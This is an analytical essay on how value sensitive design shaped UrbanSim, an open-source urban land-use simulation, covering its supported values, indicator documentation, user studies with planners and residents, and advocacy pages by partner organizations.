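# Value sensitive design in the UrbanSim urban simulation project

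## What UrbanSim is and which values its designers chose

UrbanSim is an open-source computer model that projects how a city region will develop over 20 to 30 years under different land use and transport policies. A group at the University of Washington in Seattle began building it in the late 1990s. Paul Waddell, of the university's school of public affairs, led the urban modelling, and the computer scientist Alan Borning worked with him on the software. In a 2009 slide presentation, *The UrbanSim Project*, Borning also credits colleagues and students from civil engineering, statistics, psychology and urban planning.

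The group wrote the model for regional planning agencies, the public bodies that US federal law puts in charge of planning transport in metropolitan areas. Forecasting is difficult for these agencies because roads and buildings affect each other. Suppose an agency has to choose between upgrading its railway and building a motorway around the urban core. Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2005), in *Informing Public Deliberation*, use this case to explain why it is not enough to ask how much of today's traffic the motorway could carry. The motorway may attract car-dependent development to the urban fringe, and traffic from the new residents would then fill it.

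An agency enters each option into UrbanSim as a scenario, a package of policies and investments such as a new rail line with new zoning. The agency then compares the scenarios using indicators, variables that each summarize one aspect of the simulated region, such as population density or greenhouse gas emissions. By 2009, agencies around Seattle, Detroit, Houston and Salt Lake City were using the model operationally.

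The people who argue over such comparisons often want opposite things for their region, and they have reason to care how the model works. Borning worked on this problem with Batya Friedman, of the university's Information School, and the psychologist Peter Kahn. They asked which human values the software itself should support, and how it should handle values that residents disagree about.

### How the model runs

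UrbanSim consists of several smaller models that share a database. One assigns households to locations and another assigns jobs; others estimate property prices and simulate what developers build. They simulate the region one year at a time. A travel model outside UrbanSim calculates how people would travel given the resulting pattern of homes and jobs. Its travel times are fed back into the land-use models, where they make some places more attractive and others less so in later years. This loop allows the motorway in the example to change the region around it.

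Within a simulated year, one UrbanSim model predicts which existing households will move, and another adds households that are new to the region. Both groups enter the housing market, where the available homes are those that movers have left or developers have just built. UrbanSim then matches households to homes by probability.

The usual form for such a choice is the logit model. Each available home *i* gets a score V_i, which adds up characteristics of the home and the household (price against income, say, or travel time to work), each multiplied by a weight. Modellers estimate the weights from observed data for the region. The probability that the household picks home *i* is

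P(i) = exp(V_i) / sum of exp(V_j),

where the sum runs over all the homes on offer. Take three homes with invented scores of 1, 0 and 0. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the sum is 4.72, and the probabilities are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The program then makes a random draw with those odds. The household will probably take the first home but may well end up in another, and the pattern that interests planners appears only when many thousands of households have made their draws.

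Modellers use judgment in producing the scores, though not in the arithmetic that turns them into probabilities. If the second home is a short walk from shops and a school, but the modellers have not included walking distance as a variable, the model gives it the same score as the third. If they add the variable and it is worth one point, the scores become 1, 1 and 0 and the probabilities 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. In practice the modellers would estimate all the weights again, so the other scores would shift too. Two competent modellers could disagree about whether to include the variable. For the Seattle region, according to Borning, the modellers had to estimate 18 regression models and 17 choice models, and in each of them someone with expert knowledge decides which variables to try, which to drop and occasionally which new ones to define.

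Dividing up the map also requires judgement. UrbanSim can divide a region into grid cells 150 metres on a side or work with individual land parcels, and differences within a cell do not appear in the results. Someone must then choose which results to report. Average household income may rise across a region while its poorer residents become more concentrated in a few districts, and an agency that publishes the average without an index of poverty segregation will tell the public only about the improvement. A modeller can make all of these choices honestly and still leave out what some residents care about most.

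### Value sensitive design

Borning, Friedman and Kahn approached this problem with value sensitive design (VSD), which Friedman and others had been developing since the 1990s. In VSD, designers examine human values throughout the making of a technology. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly as what a person or group considers important in life. This definition includes both morning tea and justice, but VSD emphasizes values with moral weight.

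Value sensitive design uses three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers work out who is affected, which values are at stake, and what a word such as "fairness" should mean in the case at hand. In empirical investigations, they study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical investigations, they study how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value, or build a new one that supports it. Designers go back and forth among the three, so an interview may lead them to change a definition, and the new definition may lead them to change the code. The approach assumes that a technology's features make some values easier to serve and others harder, but that much also depends on people and institutions.

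VSD also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. In a hospital's system for patient records, doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders and patients are indirect ones. UrbanSim's direct stakeholders were at first the modellers, planners and officials who ran the model or worked with its results. Nearly everyone else in the region was an indirect stakeholder.

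The second category has no natural limit. *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System* (Borning, Friedman and Kahn, 2004) points out that a region's transport decisions affect its greenhouse gas emissions, so every person on the globe and every future generation could count as a stakeholder in Seattle's roads. The paper recommends that designers consider how strongly each group is affected and set a cutoff. This is sensible, but it means designers must judge whose interests matter before they study what those people value.

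### Supported values and stakeholder values

The team's most important conceptual step was to separate two kinds of values. Explicitly supported values are those that the designers commit the system to serve. Stakeholder values are held by some, but not necessarily all, of the people affected. Borning and colleagues list many of these for urban planning, including open space, affordable housing, room for business expansion, short commutes, property rights and minimal government intervention. The distinction let the designers take a firm position on how the simulation should treat people and leave the region's future to political argument, instead of having to take sides on suburban growth or pretend that their software embodied no values.

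In 2004 they committed themselves to three supported values.

The first was fairness, which Borning and colleagues understood as freedom from bias. The model should not unfairly disadvantage any group or favour a particular policy or way of travelling. In *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008) later defined freedom from bias as "the absence of systematic and unfair discrimination" and distinguished actual from perceived bias. Designers have to address both, because a fair model will still fail in public use if many people believe it is biased. Friedman and colleagues also warned that new biases can emerge over time, so designers need a way to change indicators after the system is in use.

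The second value was accountability. Stakeholders should be able to confirm that the simulation reflects their values, judge its validity and reach an appropriate level of confidence in its output, even if that level is low. The team published the source code and ran a set of tests on every new version. A traffic light in the laboratory turned red when a test failed, and a copy on the web showed outsiders the result. The team also checked the model against history. Friedman and colleagues report that they started it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, ran it to 1994 and compared the simulated density of jobs with the real one. The correlation was 0.917 over a radius of one grid cell. However, a forecast of no change would probably have correlated well too, because most centres of employment stay where they are for 14 years. Predicting where the changes occurred would be a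 harder test.

Open code also provided less accountability than it first appears to. The first three versions of UrbanSim were in Java, and the modellers who worked with them were unwilling to read the code. After the team rewrote the system in Python, Borning said only that "a few technically savvy modelers" now read it. Residents are even less likely to do so, so for them accountability depends on explanations in ordinary language. The Indicator Browser, the team's web tool for choosing indicators and reading about them, did not provide these explanations, since its documentation was meant mainly for modellers and planners.

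The third value was democracy. The team wanted the simulation to support the democratic process, so they required that the model not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance. People should be able to say what matters most to them and judge the scenarios accordingly. In a 2005 paper, Borning and colleagues added a fourth supported value, representativeness, and listed inadequate representation of stakeholder values among the problems their new indicator designs had to address.

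Fairness and democracy both require the model to represent walking. Some residents care a great deal about neighbourhoods where they can get about on foot. If a model represents driving but not walking, they cannot use it to judge which scenario serves them better, and the car becomes the assumed normal way to travel. Representing walking requires a finer spatial scale than car travel alone, and therefore more data and computation. On a map made of zones two kilometres wide, most walks begin and end inside one zone, and the model cannot distinguish a street of shops from a street of warehouses a kilometre away. On a grid of 150-metre cells, a 600-metre walk crosses about four cells, and the model can represent the difference. The finer grid is necessary but probably not sufficient, because trips come from the outside travel model, which must also represent walking.

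Here a moral commitment led to a specific technical requirement, which is the best evidence that the supported values affected the design. This was a favourable case, though, because better data for walkers takes nothing away from drivers. The rule against favouring any stakeholder value is harder to follow with a value such as minimal government intervention. Someone who thinks public agencies should not steer growth at all may object to comparing 30-year public plans in the first place, and no indicator would resolve this objection.

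### Habermas and the limits of what software can legitimate

A fair and well-tested model is of little use if the losing side doesn't accept the model's place in the debate. Opponents may leave the planning process, or stay and dispute every number until no time is left to discuss the decision. The UrbanSim team therefore needed an account of what makes using a model legitimate, and took one from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

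Habermas used the term "communicative action" for speech in which everyone is trying to reach an understanding and nobody is manipulating anyone else. In such speech, he argued, every statement carries four implicit claims. If an official tells a public meeting that the ring motorway will turn 5,000 acres of farmland into suburbs (an invented figure), the official implicitly claims that the audience can understand the statement, that it is true, that the official sincerely means it, and that it is appropriate given the norms and values of the occasion. A listener may challenge any of the four.

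Borning and colleagues turned the claims into design goals. For the first, UrbanSim's information should be comprehensible to the whole range of stakeholders. For the second, the models and their results should represent reality reasonably well. Because software has no intentions, the team translated the third claim, sincerity, into transparency. People should be able to see that the output reflects how the models really behave and that nobody has tampered with it. The team added that access to the inner workings is not enough, because stakeholders also need to know the model's purpose and assumptions to judge when it does not apply. The fourth claim became a requirement that the information be relevant to the policy in question and as unbiased as possible.

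Habermas's theory gives a reason to treat "clear, accurate, open and fair" as a set, though a sensible engineer might have listed the same four without reading him. Failure on any one gives participants a separate, reasonable ground for rejecting the results, even if the model does well on the other three. For example, residents have good reason to withhold their agreement from a perfectly accurate model if nobody outside the agency can follow it. The theory also distinguishes acceptance that people reach through reasons from acceptance gained by impressing them with a computer.

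By meeting these goals, the team aimed only to give the model what they called legitimation potential, the capacity to help a planning process be accepted as legitimate. They did not claim this would make the process legitimate, which depends mostly on things other than the software. For example, an agency could run an excellent model after it had already made its decision in private. Borning and colleagues had conceded this in 2004, when they wrote that for stakeholder values they relied on a legitimate and democratic political process around the simulation, and that UrbanSim "would not repair a fundamentally flawed context of use".

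Legitimation potential is hard to test by looking at outcomes, because the model may have helped when a process that uses UrbanSim goes well, but the designers can blame politics when one goes badly. The team could more easily study what contributes to legitimation potential, such as whether people understood the results or thought them biased.

The UrbanSim team accepted the American philosopher Nancy Fraser's criticism of Habermas's picture of public debate. Fraser argued that people who are formally allowed to take part may still not be equal participants, because informal barriers remain, such as differences in how people speak and argue. She argued that members of subordinated groups do better when they also have publics of their own, where they can work out their position more safely before defending it in the wider debate. The team drew on this argument for the Indicator Perspectives,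 web pages on which outside organizations explain which results matter to them. However, an organization needs members, staff and some published position to fill such a page, so the pages help people whom an organization already represents sooner than those Fraser was most worried about.

### Objections to the way VSD selects values

In *Values as Lived Experience*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) object that VSD starts from a prepared list of values rather than from the values designers find in the setting. Friedman and colleagues had published such a list, with working definitions of values that often matter in system design. Designers who arrive with privacy, trust and fairness already defined will tend to sort what they hear under those headings, and may miss a concern that people express in other terms.

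By 2004 the UrbanSim team had settled on fairness, accountability and democracy as values to support, but it had not yet held its planned interviews with stakeholders. Its empirical work up to then came mostly from published literature. This matters less for the stakeholders' own values, because the literature included community projects such as Sustainable Seattle, in which hundreds of residents had helped to choose the indicators, and the team meant its interviews to check and extend the list. The three values the team chose to support had no such origin, although the interviews were to cover bias and credibility.

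The quarrel about lists rests on a disagreement about moral standing. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* states the method's position that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them, although their expression varies between cultures. Its example is that a group's belief in slavery does not make slavery acceptable. If this position is right, designers cannot simply build in whatever values they find in the setting, but they also gain considerable authority to say which values are universal.

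One of UrbanSim's designers came to think that VSD had gone too far in this direction. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) argue that the theory, and at times its presentation, "overclaims", and that this has discouraged others from adopting it. They propose that VSD temper its position on universal values and put its lists of values into context. They also want publications to include more of participants' voices and to make clearer when the researchers are speaking for themselves. They write as sympathizers and keep the three kinds of investigation, but they concede much of what Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche asked for.

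The UrbanSim team gave a partial answer in 2005, before either critique appeared. Borning and colleagues wrote that supported values differ from designer values because they must be justified by a principled analysis of the arguments for including them, not by personal preference. The current web page *About VSD* still separates designer values, explicitly supported values and stakeholder values for any project. In 2004 the team had also remarked that it would be hard to find anyone in favour of a biased simulation or less accountability, and that nobody had challenged the commitment.

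This reply deals well with the charge that the values were arbitrary. A resident who dislikes the designers' politics can still examine the case for freedom from bias and find it sound. The reply is weaker against objections about the order of events and who took part. The designers drew up the list and analysed the arguments for it themselves, and the lack of a challenge means little because the people who might have raised one had not yet been interviewed. People can also agree on the word "fairness" without agreeing on what it means. The team took it to mean that the model should not privilege any group or mode of transport. Residents of a neighbourhood with bad bus service and heavy traffic fumes might say that fairness means giving their problems extra weight. Under the team's scheme, they could press that claim as a stakeholder value, called environmental justice, and ask for an indicator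 to support it, but they would have had no part in deciding what fairness meant for the model itself.

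## Making the model's results understandable

A resident who wants UrbanSim to report on environmental justice must first find out which indicators it already has and what each one measures. When the team began its work on indicators, even a modeller would have had trouble with this. According to Borning and colleagues, there was no single list of the working indicators and no single place for their definitions. The code that calculated them was mixed in with the simulation code, which made it awkward to add a new one. The team also had no easy way to make sure that the documentation still matched the code.

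Definitions matter because one name can refer to different quantities. Suppose 10,000 people live in a district of 1,000 acres, of which 400 are used for housing. Its population density is 10 people per acre if a planner divides by all the land, and 25 if the planner divides by residential land only. Both measures are reasonable, but a reader who compares two districts using a different measure for each could misjudge which is more crowded.

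The team listed nine problems of this kind and expected little argument about fixing most of them. The last two were harder because their goals conflicted. The information about indicators should not look biased, but it should also let people argue that a particular indicator matters. The team addressed the first seven problems, and part of the eighth, with the Indicator Browser and the Technical Documentation inside it.

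### What different readers need to see

Complaints about "black box" urban models, in which people can see the inputs and outputs but nothing in between, go back at least to 1973, when the planner Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*. Publishing UrbanSim's source code had not made the model understandable to most people, because few modellers were willing to read it. Code also leaves things out. The few lines that add up a region's vacant land show how the program gets the total, but not why planners track it or when it is misleading.

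Borning and colleagues wanted transparency in the reports that officials and the public read, the documentation of the model's outputs, the specifications of the models, and the code. Each suits different people. An elected official choosing between a railway and a motorway needs a report that states the main assumptions, such as the future price of oil. The planner who writes that report needs the definition, units and known weaknesses of every figure in it. A modeller needs to compare the specification with the code. Residents need the official's report in ordinary language, and probably a way to relate a regional total to their own street or journey to work.

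Starting with documentation for planners and modellers was sensible, because a planner who misunderstands an indicator will pass the mistake on to everyone who reads their report. But this order left most residents' needs for later.

### Three prototypes

The team sketched the first Indicator Browser on a whiteboard and then built it in Microsoft Access, a desktop database program. The lower part of the screen listed the available indicators in eight categories. The upper part listed the indicators the user had chosen and showed how many came from each category, so a planner who had chosen six economic indicators and no environmental ones would notice the imbalance.

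By showing these counts, the designers suggested that a good selection draws on many categories. Whether a selection looked balanced therefore depended on how they had defined the categories, and some indicators fit more than one. Friedman and colleagues give the example of mean household income, which is an economic indicator but also belongs under social conditions when calculated for each neighbourhood, because it then shows where wealth and poverty are concentrated.

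For the second prototype, the team moved to web pages and documented each of the 40 indicators then working. The designers disagreed about how to categorize the indicators. Some schemes might strike users as biased and so damage the model's legitimation potential. The argument lasted many months and nearly stalled the project. The designers got past it by including several schemes and letting users switch between them with tabs. One scheme, with the headings economics, environment and social, drew on research into how people think about the environment, on community indicator projects and on the policy literature, according to Friedman, Kahn and Borning.

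The tabs were a reasonable solution, but the labels may have been a smaller problem than the missing indicators. Friedman and colleagues later sorted UrbanSim's indicators into five categories. They found that, before a round of additions, 23 of the 41 concerned land use and real estate and none concerned environmental impacts, so an environmentalist would have been poorly served however the indicators were labeled.

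The team then showed the documentation to nine people, five with a background in modelling and four in policy. Each person thought aloud while browsing, and the designers revised the pages before the next session. The strongest criticism concerned neutrality and led to two changes.

The first change was to remove a field called "desired direction", which stated whether a rise in the indicator was good or bad. People disagreed about the desired direction of many indicators, and some participants thought that even the field's name conveyed bias. Few people in the Pacific Northwest want fewer salmon, one of the examples in the prototype, but someone who wants shops within walking distance may hope population density rises, while a neighbour who wants a large garden may hope it falls. The team moved such judgements to separate pages written from the viewpoint of outside organizations, so a newcomer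 can no longer tell from the indicator's own page why anyone would welcome or fear a change.

The second change was to drop the distinction between diagnostic indicators, which modellers use to check that the program is working properly, and evaluative indicators, which planners use to judge policies. The designers had labelled "Acres of Developable Land" as diagnostic. Several participants objected that real estate developers would care a great deal about it as a matter of policy, and a state realtors' association later featured the acreage of vacant developable land on its own UrbanSim page. In applying a label they thought was technical, the designers were deciding whose concerns counted as policy. They replaced the distinction with a prominent warning on the few indicators that reflect only quirks of the simulation and are useless for judging policies.

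Friedman and colleagues later wrote that their design assumes only that mainly descriptive material can usefully be kept apart from advocacy, not that any presentation can be entirely neutral. The experience with these two fields supports this more modest claim. In both cases, the designers learned of the problem from people who didn't share their assumptions. Nine people can reveal only some of the assumptions that people across a whole region would dispute.

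### The page for one indicator

In the third prototype, the page for an indicator such as "Acres of vacant developable land" has eleven parts. It starts with the name, a definition and advice on interpreting the results. It then gives the units and precision, related indicators, a specification of how to compute the figure, its known limitations and its relation to the simulation models. The last three parts are a note on where the indicator came from and who has used it, the code that computes it and a test of that code.

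The code and the test are "live", meaning that the website fetches them from the program each time someone opens the page, so readers always see the current code. This was practical because UrbanSim writes its results to a database, and each indicator could be a separate query in SQL, a standard language for retrieving and combining data. The team no longer had to work through the simulation code to add or change an indicator.

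The test supplies input data and the answer the query should give. For vacant land, the input might be three grid cells with 2, 0 and 5 developable acres, and the expected answer would be 7. Any other result means something is wrong with the query. If it returns 7, the addition works, but the modellers still don't know whether the simulated developers built in the right places. A resident who sees that an indicator has passed its test could easily mistake this for evidence that the forecast is right.

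The live sections also leave one of the original problems partly unsolved. People write the definition, advice and limitations by hand, so these can go out of date when a programmer changes the query. The page shows the text and the code side by side, so a reader who knows SQL can spot a mismatch, but most planners will still depend on the text.

Later work also documented limitations. In *UrbanSim Capstone Indicators for Equity and Welfare Project*, Chrisinger, Choi and colleagues (2007) gave formulas for the Gini coefficient, a single number for how unequally something such as income is distributed, and included a section on its limitations. This indicator needs such a section because two regions can have the same coefficient even if one has a few very rich households and the other has many very poor ones.

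### A study with eight planners

Borning and colleagues tested the third prototype with eight current or prospective UrbanSim users recruited at a meeting of the model's user group. The participants had between 1 and 22 years of experience in urban planning. In interviews of about 75 minutes, they estimated how long certain tasks would take them in their current practice. They then saw a demonstration of the Indicator Browser and did the tasks with it.

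| Task | Median estimate for current practice | Median time with the browser | Faster than own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define nonresidential square feet | 10–20 min | 1.7 min | 6 of 7 |
| Relate residential density to household density | 10–20 min | 2.8 min | 7 of 7 |
| Find three indicators of economic growth | 20–60 min | 2.4 min | 7 of 7 |
| Interpret jobs-housing balance in terms of commuting time | 20–60 min | 2.0 min | 6 of 6 |

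Across all tasks, the median time with the browser was 2.1 minutes, while participants' median estimate of the time they would normally need was 20 to 60 minutes. The browser was faster in 26 of the 27 cases with both a measured time and an estimate. Participants estimated that they would normally consult two or three sources for each task, but everyone who succeeded in the study needed only the browser. An expert judged 25 of the 31 answers (81%) correct.

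The baseline is weak because participants guessed how long the tasks usually took them instead of being timed. Someone who imagines hunting for a definition may think of the worst occasion, or include the wait for a colleague to reply. The differences between the guesses and the measured times were statistically significant for all four tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the guesses could still be too high. They would have to be about ten times too high for the browser's advantage to disappear, so it probably did save time, though how much is unknown.

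Accuracy is harder to judge, because the study had no comparison for it. Planners who spend half an hour with their usual sources might get more or less than 81% of such questions right. Accuracy matters more than speed for public decisions, since an agency can spare the half hour but may not notice a wrong explanation of jobs-housing balance in its report. Asking half the planners to use their usual sources, and timing and marking both halves, would have allowed a comparison of both speed and accuracy, though only a rough one with eight people.

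The interviewers also read out opposing views on ten design choices and asked participants which was closer to their own. The planners clearly favoured the advice on interpretation, the limitations, the live code and the tests. The p-values for these were 0.008 or lower, and a two-sided test gives 0.008 when eight out of eight people agree. The planners also wanted the indicators in categories. However, they showed no preference between a scheme based on the planning literature and one based on how non-experts think, so their answers did not settle the designers' months-long argument.

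The study's last exercise tested whether the indicators covered what people cared about. At the start, each participant had written down three or four values or policies that mattered in their own region, 31 in all. Only 18 fell within UrbanSim's scope at the time, which was land use, real estate, employment and demography. The interviewers ran out of time for six of the 18, and participants judged two others unsuited to indicators. Participants found informative indicators for nine of the remaining ten.

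The paper reports this as 90%, which is correct for the ten concerns that participants tried, but they stated 31 concerns in all, and nine of 31 is 29%. They skipped six for lack of time. If all six had found a match, the total would have been 15 of 31, or 48%. For this group, then, the indicators covered between 29% and 48% of the stated concerns, and the participants themselves decided what counted as informative.

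The largest loss was the 13 values and policies outside the model's scope, which better documentation could not have recovered. For instance, transport indicators were then available only in the separate travel model. The team asked whether the browser should also list indicators that people want but UrbanSim cannot yet produce, and the planners showed no preference. The case for listing them is strong, because users who see only what the model can calculate may forget what it leaves out.

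### Household Indicators

All eight participants were planners or had planning experience. Residents have a different difficulty, even when a measure is clearly defined. Janet Davis (2008) points out in *Engaging and Informing Citizens with Household Indicators* that measures such as total minutes of vehicle delay are abstract to people without planning expertise and hard to compare with their experience of the city today. Suppose a scenario adds two million minutes of delay a day in a region with a million drivers. A resident can't tell from that total whether every driver loses two more minutes, or one in ten loses twenty more and the rest lose none.

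Davis designed a web interface that presents the simulation's results from the point of view of a single household. UrbanSim's *Research* page lists a short paper by Davis on the idea and a dissertation by Davis on UrbanSim's indicators, both from 2006. The abstract of the 2008 paper describes the design and reports no test results.

The approach improves accountability. Few residents can check a regional total, but most know how long their own journey to work takes. If the tool gives 20 minutes for a journey that takes 40, they have found a possible error and a good reason to question the forecast.

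Users may mistake a personal figure for a prediction about their own household. UrbanSim uses random draws to determine where households live. Suppose each of 1,000 similar households has a 30% chance of moving over some period. If the draws are independent, about 300 will move, and in most runs the number will be between 270 and 330. The total is fairly steady, but whether a particular household moves can change from one run to the next. If a tool took one simulated household from one run and presented it as the user's own, the result would be mostly due to chance.

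Tests of the model's accuracy do not check its predictions for individual households either. UrbanSim's *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?* reports a correlation of 0.974 between predicted and observed households in 2020, after ten simulated years. Like the earlier figure for Eugene and Springfield, this correlation may be high largely because some places barely changed, so UrbanSim also compared the predicted and actual changes by census tract. A tract typically has several thousand residents, so a model could predict the change in every tract perfectly and still be wrong about most of the households in them.

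A safer design would show the range of results for similar households across many runs, but in 2009 Borning still listed the presentation of uncertainty among the group's current projects. The forecasts also extend up to 30 years ahead, and by then a couple with small children may have retired and moved. A forecast of "your commute in 2035" would then describe the commute of someone else living at their old address.

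Even an accurate household figure could narrow the debate. It is useful for a resident to know that a new motorway will save them five minutes a day, but that figure does not show how the motorway will affect the people whose homes lie in its path or those who will breathe its fumes. Residents would need to see the household and regional results together, with the regional results explained well enough that they do not skip to their own.

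## Letting opposing groups interpret the same results

Residents who understand a regional figure may still disagree about whether a rise in it is good. The designers removed such judgements from the Technical Documentation but allowed them in the Indicator Perspectives, the pages written from the viewpoint of outside organizations.

Friedman and colleagues borrowed the arrangement from Washington State's voters' pamphlet. For each ballot initiative, the state's Attorney General writes an official title and a factual description of its legal and fiscal effects. Supporters and opponents write their arguments and rebuttals in separate sections. Friedman and colleagues also compare the design to a newspaper that keeps its opinion pages apart from the news. They acknowledge that even the official part can be disputed, and mention that people often sue over an initiative's title.

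In UrbanSim, each perspective links to the documentation of the indicators it mentions, so someone who reads a claim about sprawl can go straight to the definition and the code. These perspectives differ from the voters' pamphlet in two ways. A ballot initiative has two sides, but any number of organizations may have a view on how a region should grow, so somebody has to choose which of them to invite. The two sides in the pamphlet also answer each other, whereas Friedman and colleagues describe no rebuttals between UrbanSim's partners.

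### The three partners

The team looked for organizations with different politics and roles in the region, and preferred those that had already published their views. It began with an environmental group, a county government and a business association.

Northwest Environment Watch, later renamed the Sightline Institute, tracked seven regional trends in its Cascadia Scorecard. When the first edition came out, Hess reported in *Washington ranks high on human health* that the state did well on lifespans and forest stewardship but lagged in energy efficiency and "smart growth". The group devoted its UrbanSim page to sprawl, which it blamed for oil consumption, greenhouse gas emissions and the loss of farmland, and for reducing walking to a form of recreation. The page linked to two indicators. "Population Density" is mapped by neighbourhood and shows which areas are compact and which are spread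 out. "Fraction of Population Living in Compact Neighborhoods" gives one number for the whole region.

King County, which includes Seattle, already ran a benchmark programme to check whether its growth policies were working. The county describes 45 indicators in five policy areas: economics, environment, affordable housing, land use and transport. UrbanSim could then supply indicators only for land use, so the county's perspective covered only that area in detail. For each indicator, the county stated the outcome that countywide policy called for. The benchmark report by King County (2002) has entries of the same type. In one, the desired outcome is a greater share of growth in urban areas and less in rural ones, measured by the percentage of new housing units built in each. The county explained that it wanted a simulation because benchmarks show what its policies have done so far, while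 UrbanSim could project the same indicators under policies the county had not yet tried.

The Washington Association of Realtors based its page on its Quality of Life programme, whose principles include a strong economy, good schools and plenty of housing. The association developed the housing principle, arguing that a region cannot have enough homes unless it sets aside enough land for them. The page linked to "Population", "Number of Households" and "Acres of Vacant Developable Land".

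These choices could matter if, to take an invented example, the region drew a growth boundary and forbade most building beyond it. Population density inside the boundary would probably rise, and the acreage of vacant developable land would fall. Northwest Environment Watch could present the first result as a success, the realtors could present the second as a warning of a housing shortage, and both would be quoting the same run of the model correctly. Neither page features the other side's indicator, so a rebuttal would have helped residents who read only one page to see the trade-off.

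The researchers offered each organization the chance to write its own perspective, but all three asked the researchers to write a first draft from their published material. Members of one organization then edited their pages themselves, while the other two sent comments and the researchers made the changes. This was a practical way to start, and the organizations could correct anything that misrepresented them. But a first draft determines much of the emphasis, and the researchers wrote these drafts even though the pages were supposed to protect their own neutrality.

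### Deciding which indicators to build

The partners soon wanted indicators that UrbanSim did not have. The team let them recommend new ones. Because money, data and staff were limited, it weighed three considerations in deciding which to build first.

The first was coverage. The team had drawn up classifications of what people value in cities, meant to include every value. The one with economic, environmental and social headings divided environmental values into air, water, land and vegetation, animals, and resource consumption. An empty category suggested that work was needed. The team wanted rough parity between categories but not equal numbers of indicators, because one indicator that captures a problem well is better than four loosely related to it. An urban model cannot represent some things that people value, such as good theatre and music.

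The second consideration was what partners and other stakeholders asked for. The designers allowed themselves to tell a partner that an indicator would be easy, hard or impossible to build, but not that it was unimportant. They gave an issue higher priority if many stakeholders cared about it. But they did not want a simple majority vote, because some issues, such as wheelchair access, have moral weight even when they affect few people. If most residents preferred a better measure of commuting times, a vote would put wheelchair users last every time, and they would have no way to compare scenarios on access, which determines whether they can get around at all.

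The third consideration was practicality, which included programming difficulty, available data, legal requirements and funding. The designers named the other two partly to avoid deciding everything on practical grounds alone.

This list is sensible, but it gives no way to weigh one consideration against another. The moral exception also depends on someone judging which minority claims are moral. Wheelchair access is an easy case, but a rural landowner might say that a growth boundary also morally wrongs a minority by taking away the value of their property. The team would have had to decide whether to treat that as a moral claim or as another preference, and Friedman and colleagues report no case in which it faced such a choice.

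The process led to 13 new indicators, 24% of the 54 that UrbanSim then had. Eight concerned transport, such as the percentage of trips by public transport, and four concerned environmental impacts, including greenhouse gas emissions. The last was the fraction of the population living in compact neighbourhoods. Northwest Environment Watch and King County had both asked for environmental and transport indicators, and the classification had gaps in the same areas. Friedman and colleagues say that the partners' requests played a "pivotal role" in raising the priority of this work. That may well be right, but the requests matched the gaps, so the team did not have to choose between them. The indicators had been missing because they required closer integration with the separate travel model, which a land use and transport project might eventually have undertaken without being asked.

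### How much power the partners had

Participatory Design, a method developed in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, involves the people who will use a technology as equal partners in designing it. In the Utopia project, for instance, researchers worked with publishers and graphics unions. Borning and colleagues point out that the method originally relied on laws that gave workers a say in design decisions, and on a fairly homogeneous culture with shared values. Its practitioners also developed techniques for reducing the power gap between workers and managers.

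The UrbanSim team thought an equal partnership with every stakeholder on every part of the simulation was impractical. Instead, it varied how much control its partners had over different parts. An organization had more than an equal share of control over its own perspective, since it could decide what to say there without anyone else's agreement, including the designers'. It had less than an equal share over new indicators, because it could recommend them but the team made the decision.

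The partners had most control over the commentary and least over the model. This matters because an organization can only comment on results that the model calculates. Before the additions, Northwest Environment Watch could write what it liked about greenhouse gases but had no UrbanSim figures on them to link to. The team also had no legal obligation to listen to the partners. A partner's main leverage was probably its ability to leave, which would have been awkward for a project that had only one business group and needed to look balanced.

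Still, traditional Participatory Design would have left these organizations out. It focuses on the workers and managers of the organization that will use the system, here the staff and officials of regional planning agencies. Value sensitive design included people outside the agencies, but gave them a weaker position than Participatory Design gives the people it includes.

### What 20 residents thought

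The team interviewed 20 people from four Seattle neighbourhoods for 90 minutes each to find out whether advocacy would damage the model's standing. The participants explored the three perspectives and the Technical Documentation and answered questions about their content. They then judged each perspective and the documentation separately, the perspectives together as a framework that other organizations could join, and the whole system.

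At least 80% found each of these coherent and informative. Opinions differed more on the remaining questions:

| Percentage who said it... | Northwest Environment Watch | King County | Realtors | All perspectives | Technical Documentation | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is useful for supporting diverse opinions | 37 | 68 | 56 | 83† | 85† | 100† |
| is useful for advocating certain views | 89† | 70 | 95† | 94† | 71 | 89† |
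| is useful for the democratic process | 68 | 90† | 67 | 89† | 70 | 89† |
| would be all right as the only information on indicators | 15† | 30 | 15† | 25† | 20† | 55 |
| would not discriminate unfairly as the only information | 20† | 25† | 10† | 35 | 35 | 55 |

A dagger marks a figure that differs significantly from 50% in an exact two-sided test, recomputed from the counts that the percentages imply. In the electronic text of the paper, every figure in these rows except the two of 55% has an asterisk for significance, but eleven of those asterisks cannot be right. For example, 56% is 10 people out of 18, and if opinion were evenly split, a result at least that far from half would occur about four times in five. The incorrect asterisks may be a formatting error, because the researchers give p-values in their prose only for figures that pass the test.

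Everyone who gave a rating found the whole system useful for supporting diverse opinions, and 89% found it useful for the democratic process. Only 55% (11 of 20 people) thought it would be all right as the sole source on indicators, which is weak support. Being acceptable as the sole source is a higher standard than being useful, since people can find a system useful and still want other sources. With so few people, the true figure among similar residents could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. The researchers counted unsure answers to the last two questions as unfavourable, so fewer than 45% may have objected.

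Some participants said the system lacked a common language for different groups, a way for the public to comment, or access for people who were less organized. Others worried about manipulation. One recalled a man who brought results from a transport model to local meetings, where everyone else was at a disadvantage because they lacked the expertise to use the model. Those who approved mentioned the balance of views, the amount of information, and being able to add whatever was missing.

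### Whether the combination added legitimacy

Friedman and colleagues concluded that more people saw the whole system as supporting legitimacy than saw any of its components that way. They sorted the material into three levels: the individual perspectives, the perspectives framework and the Technical Documentation, and the whole system. They counted a participant as favourable to a level only if the participant approved of everything in it. On whether the material would be all right on its own, 5% of participants were favourable to the individual perspectives, 5% to the framework and the Technical Documentation, and 55% to the whole system.

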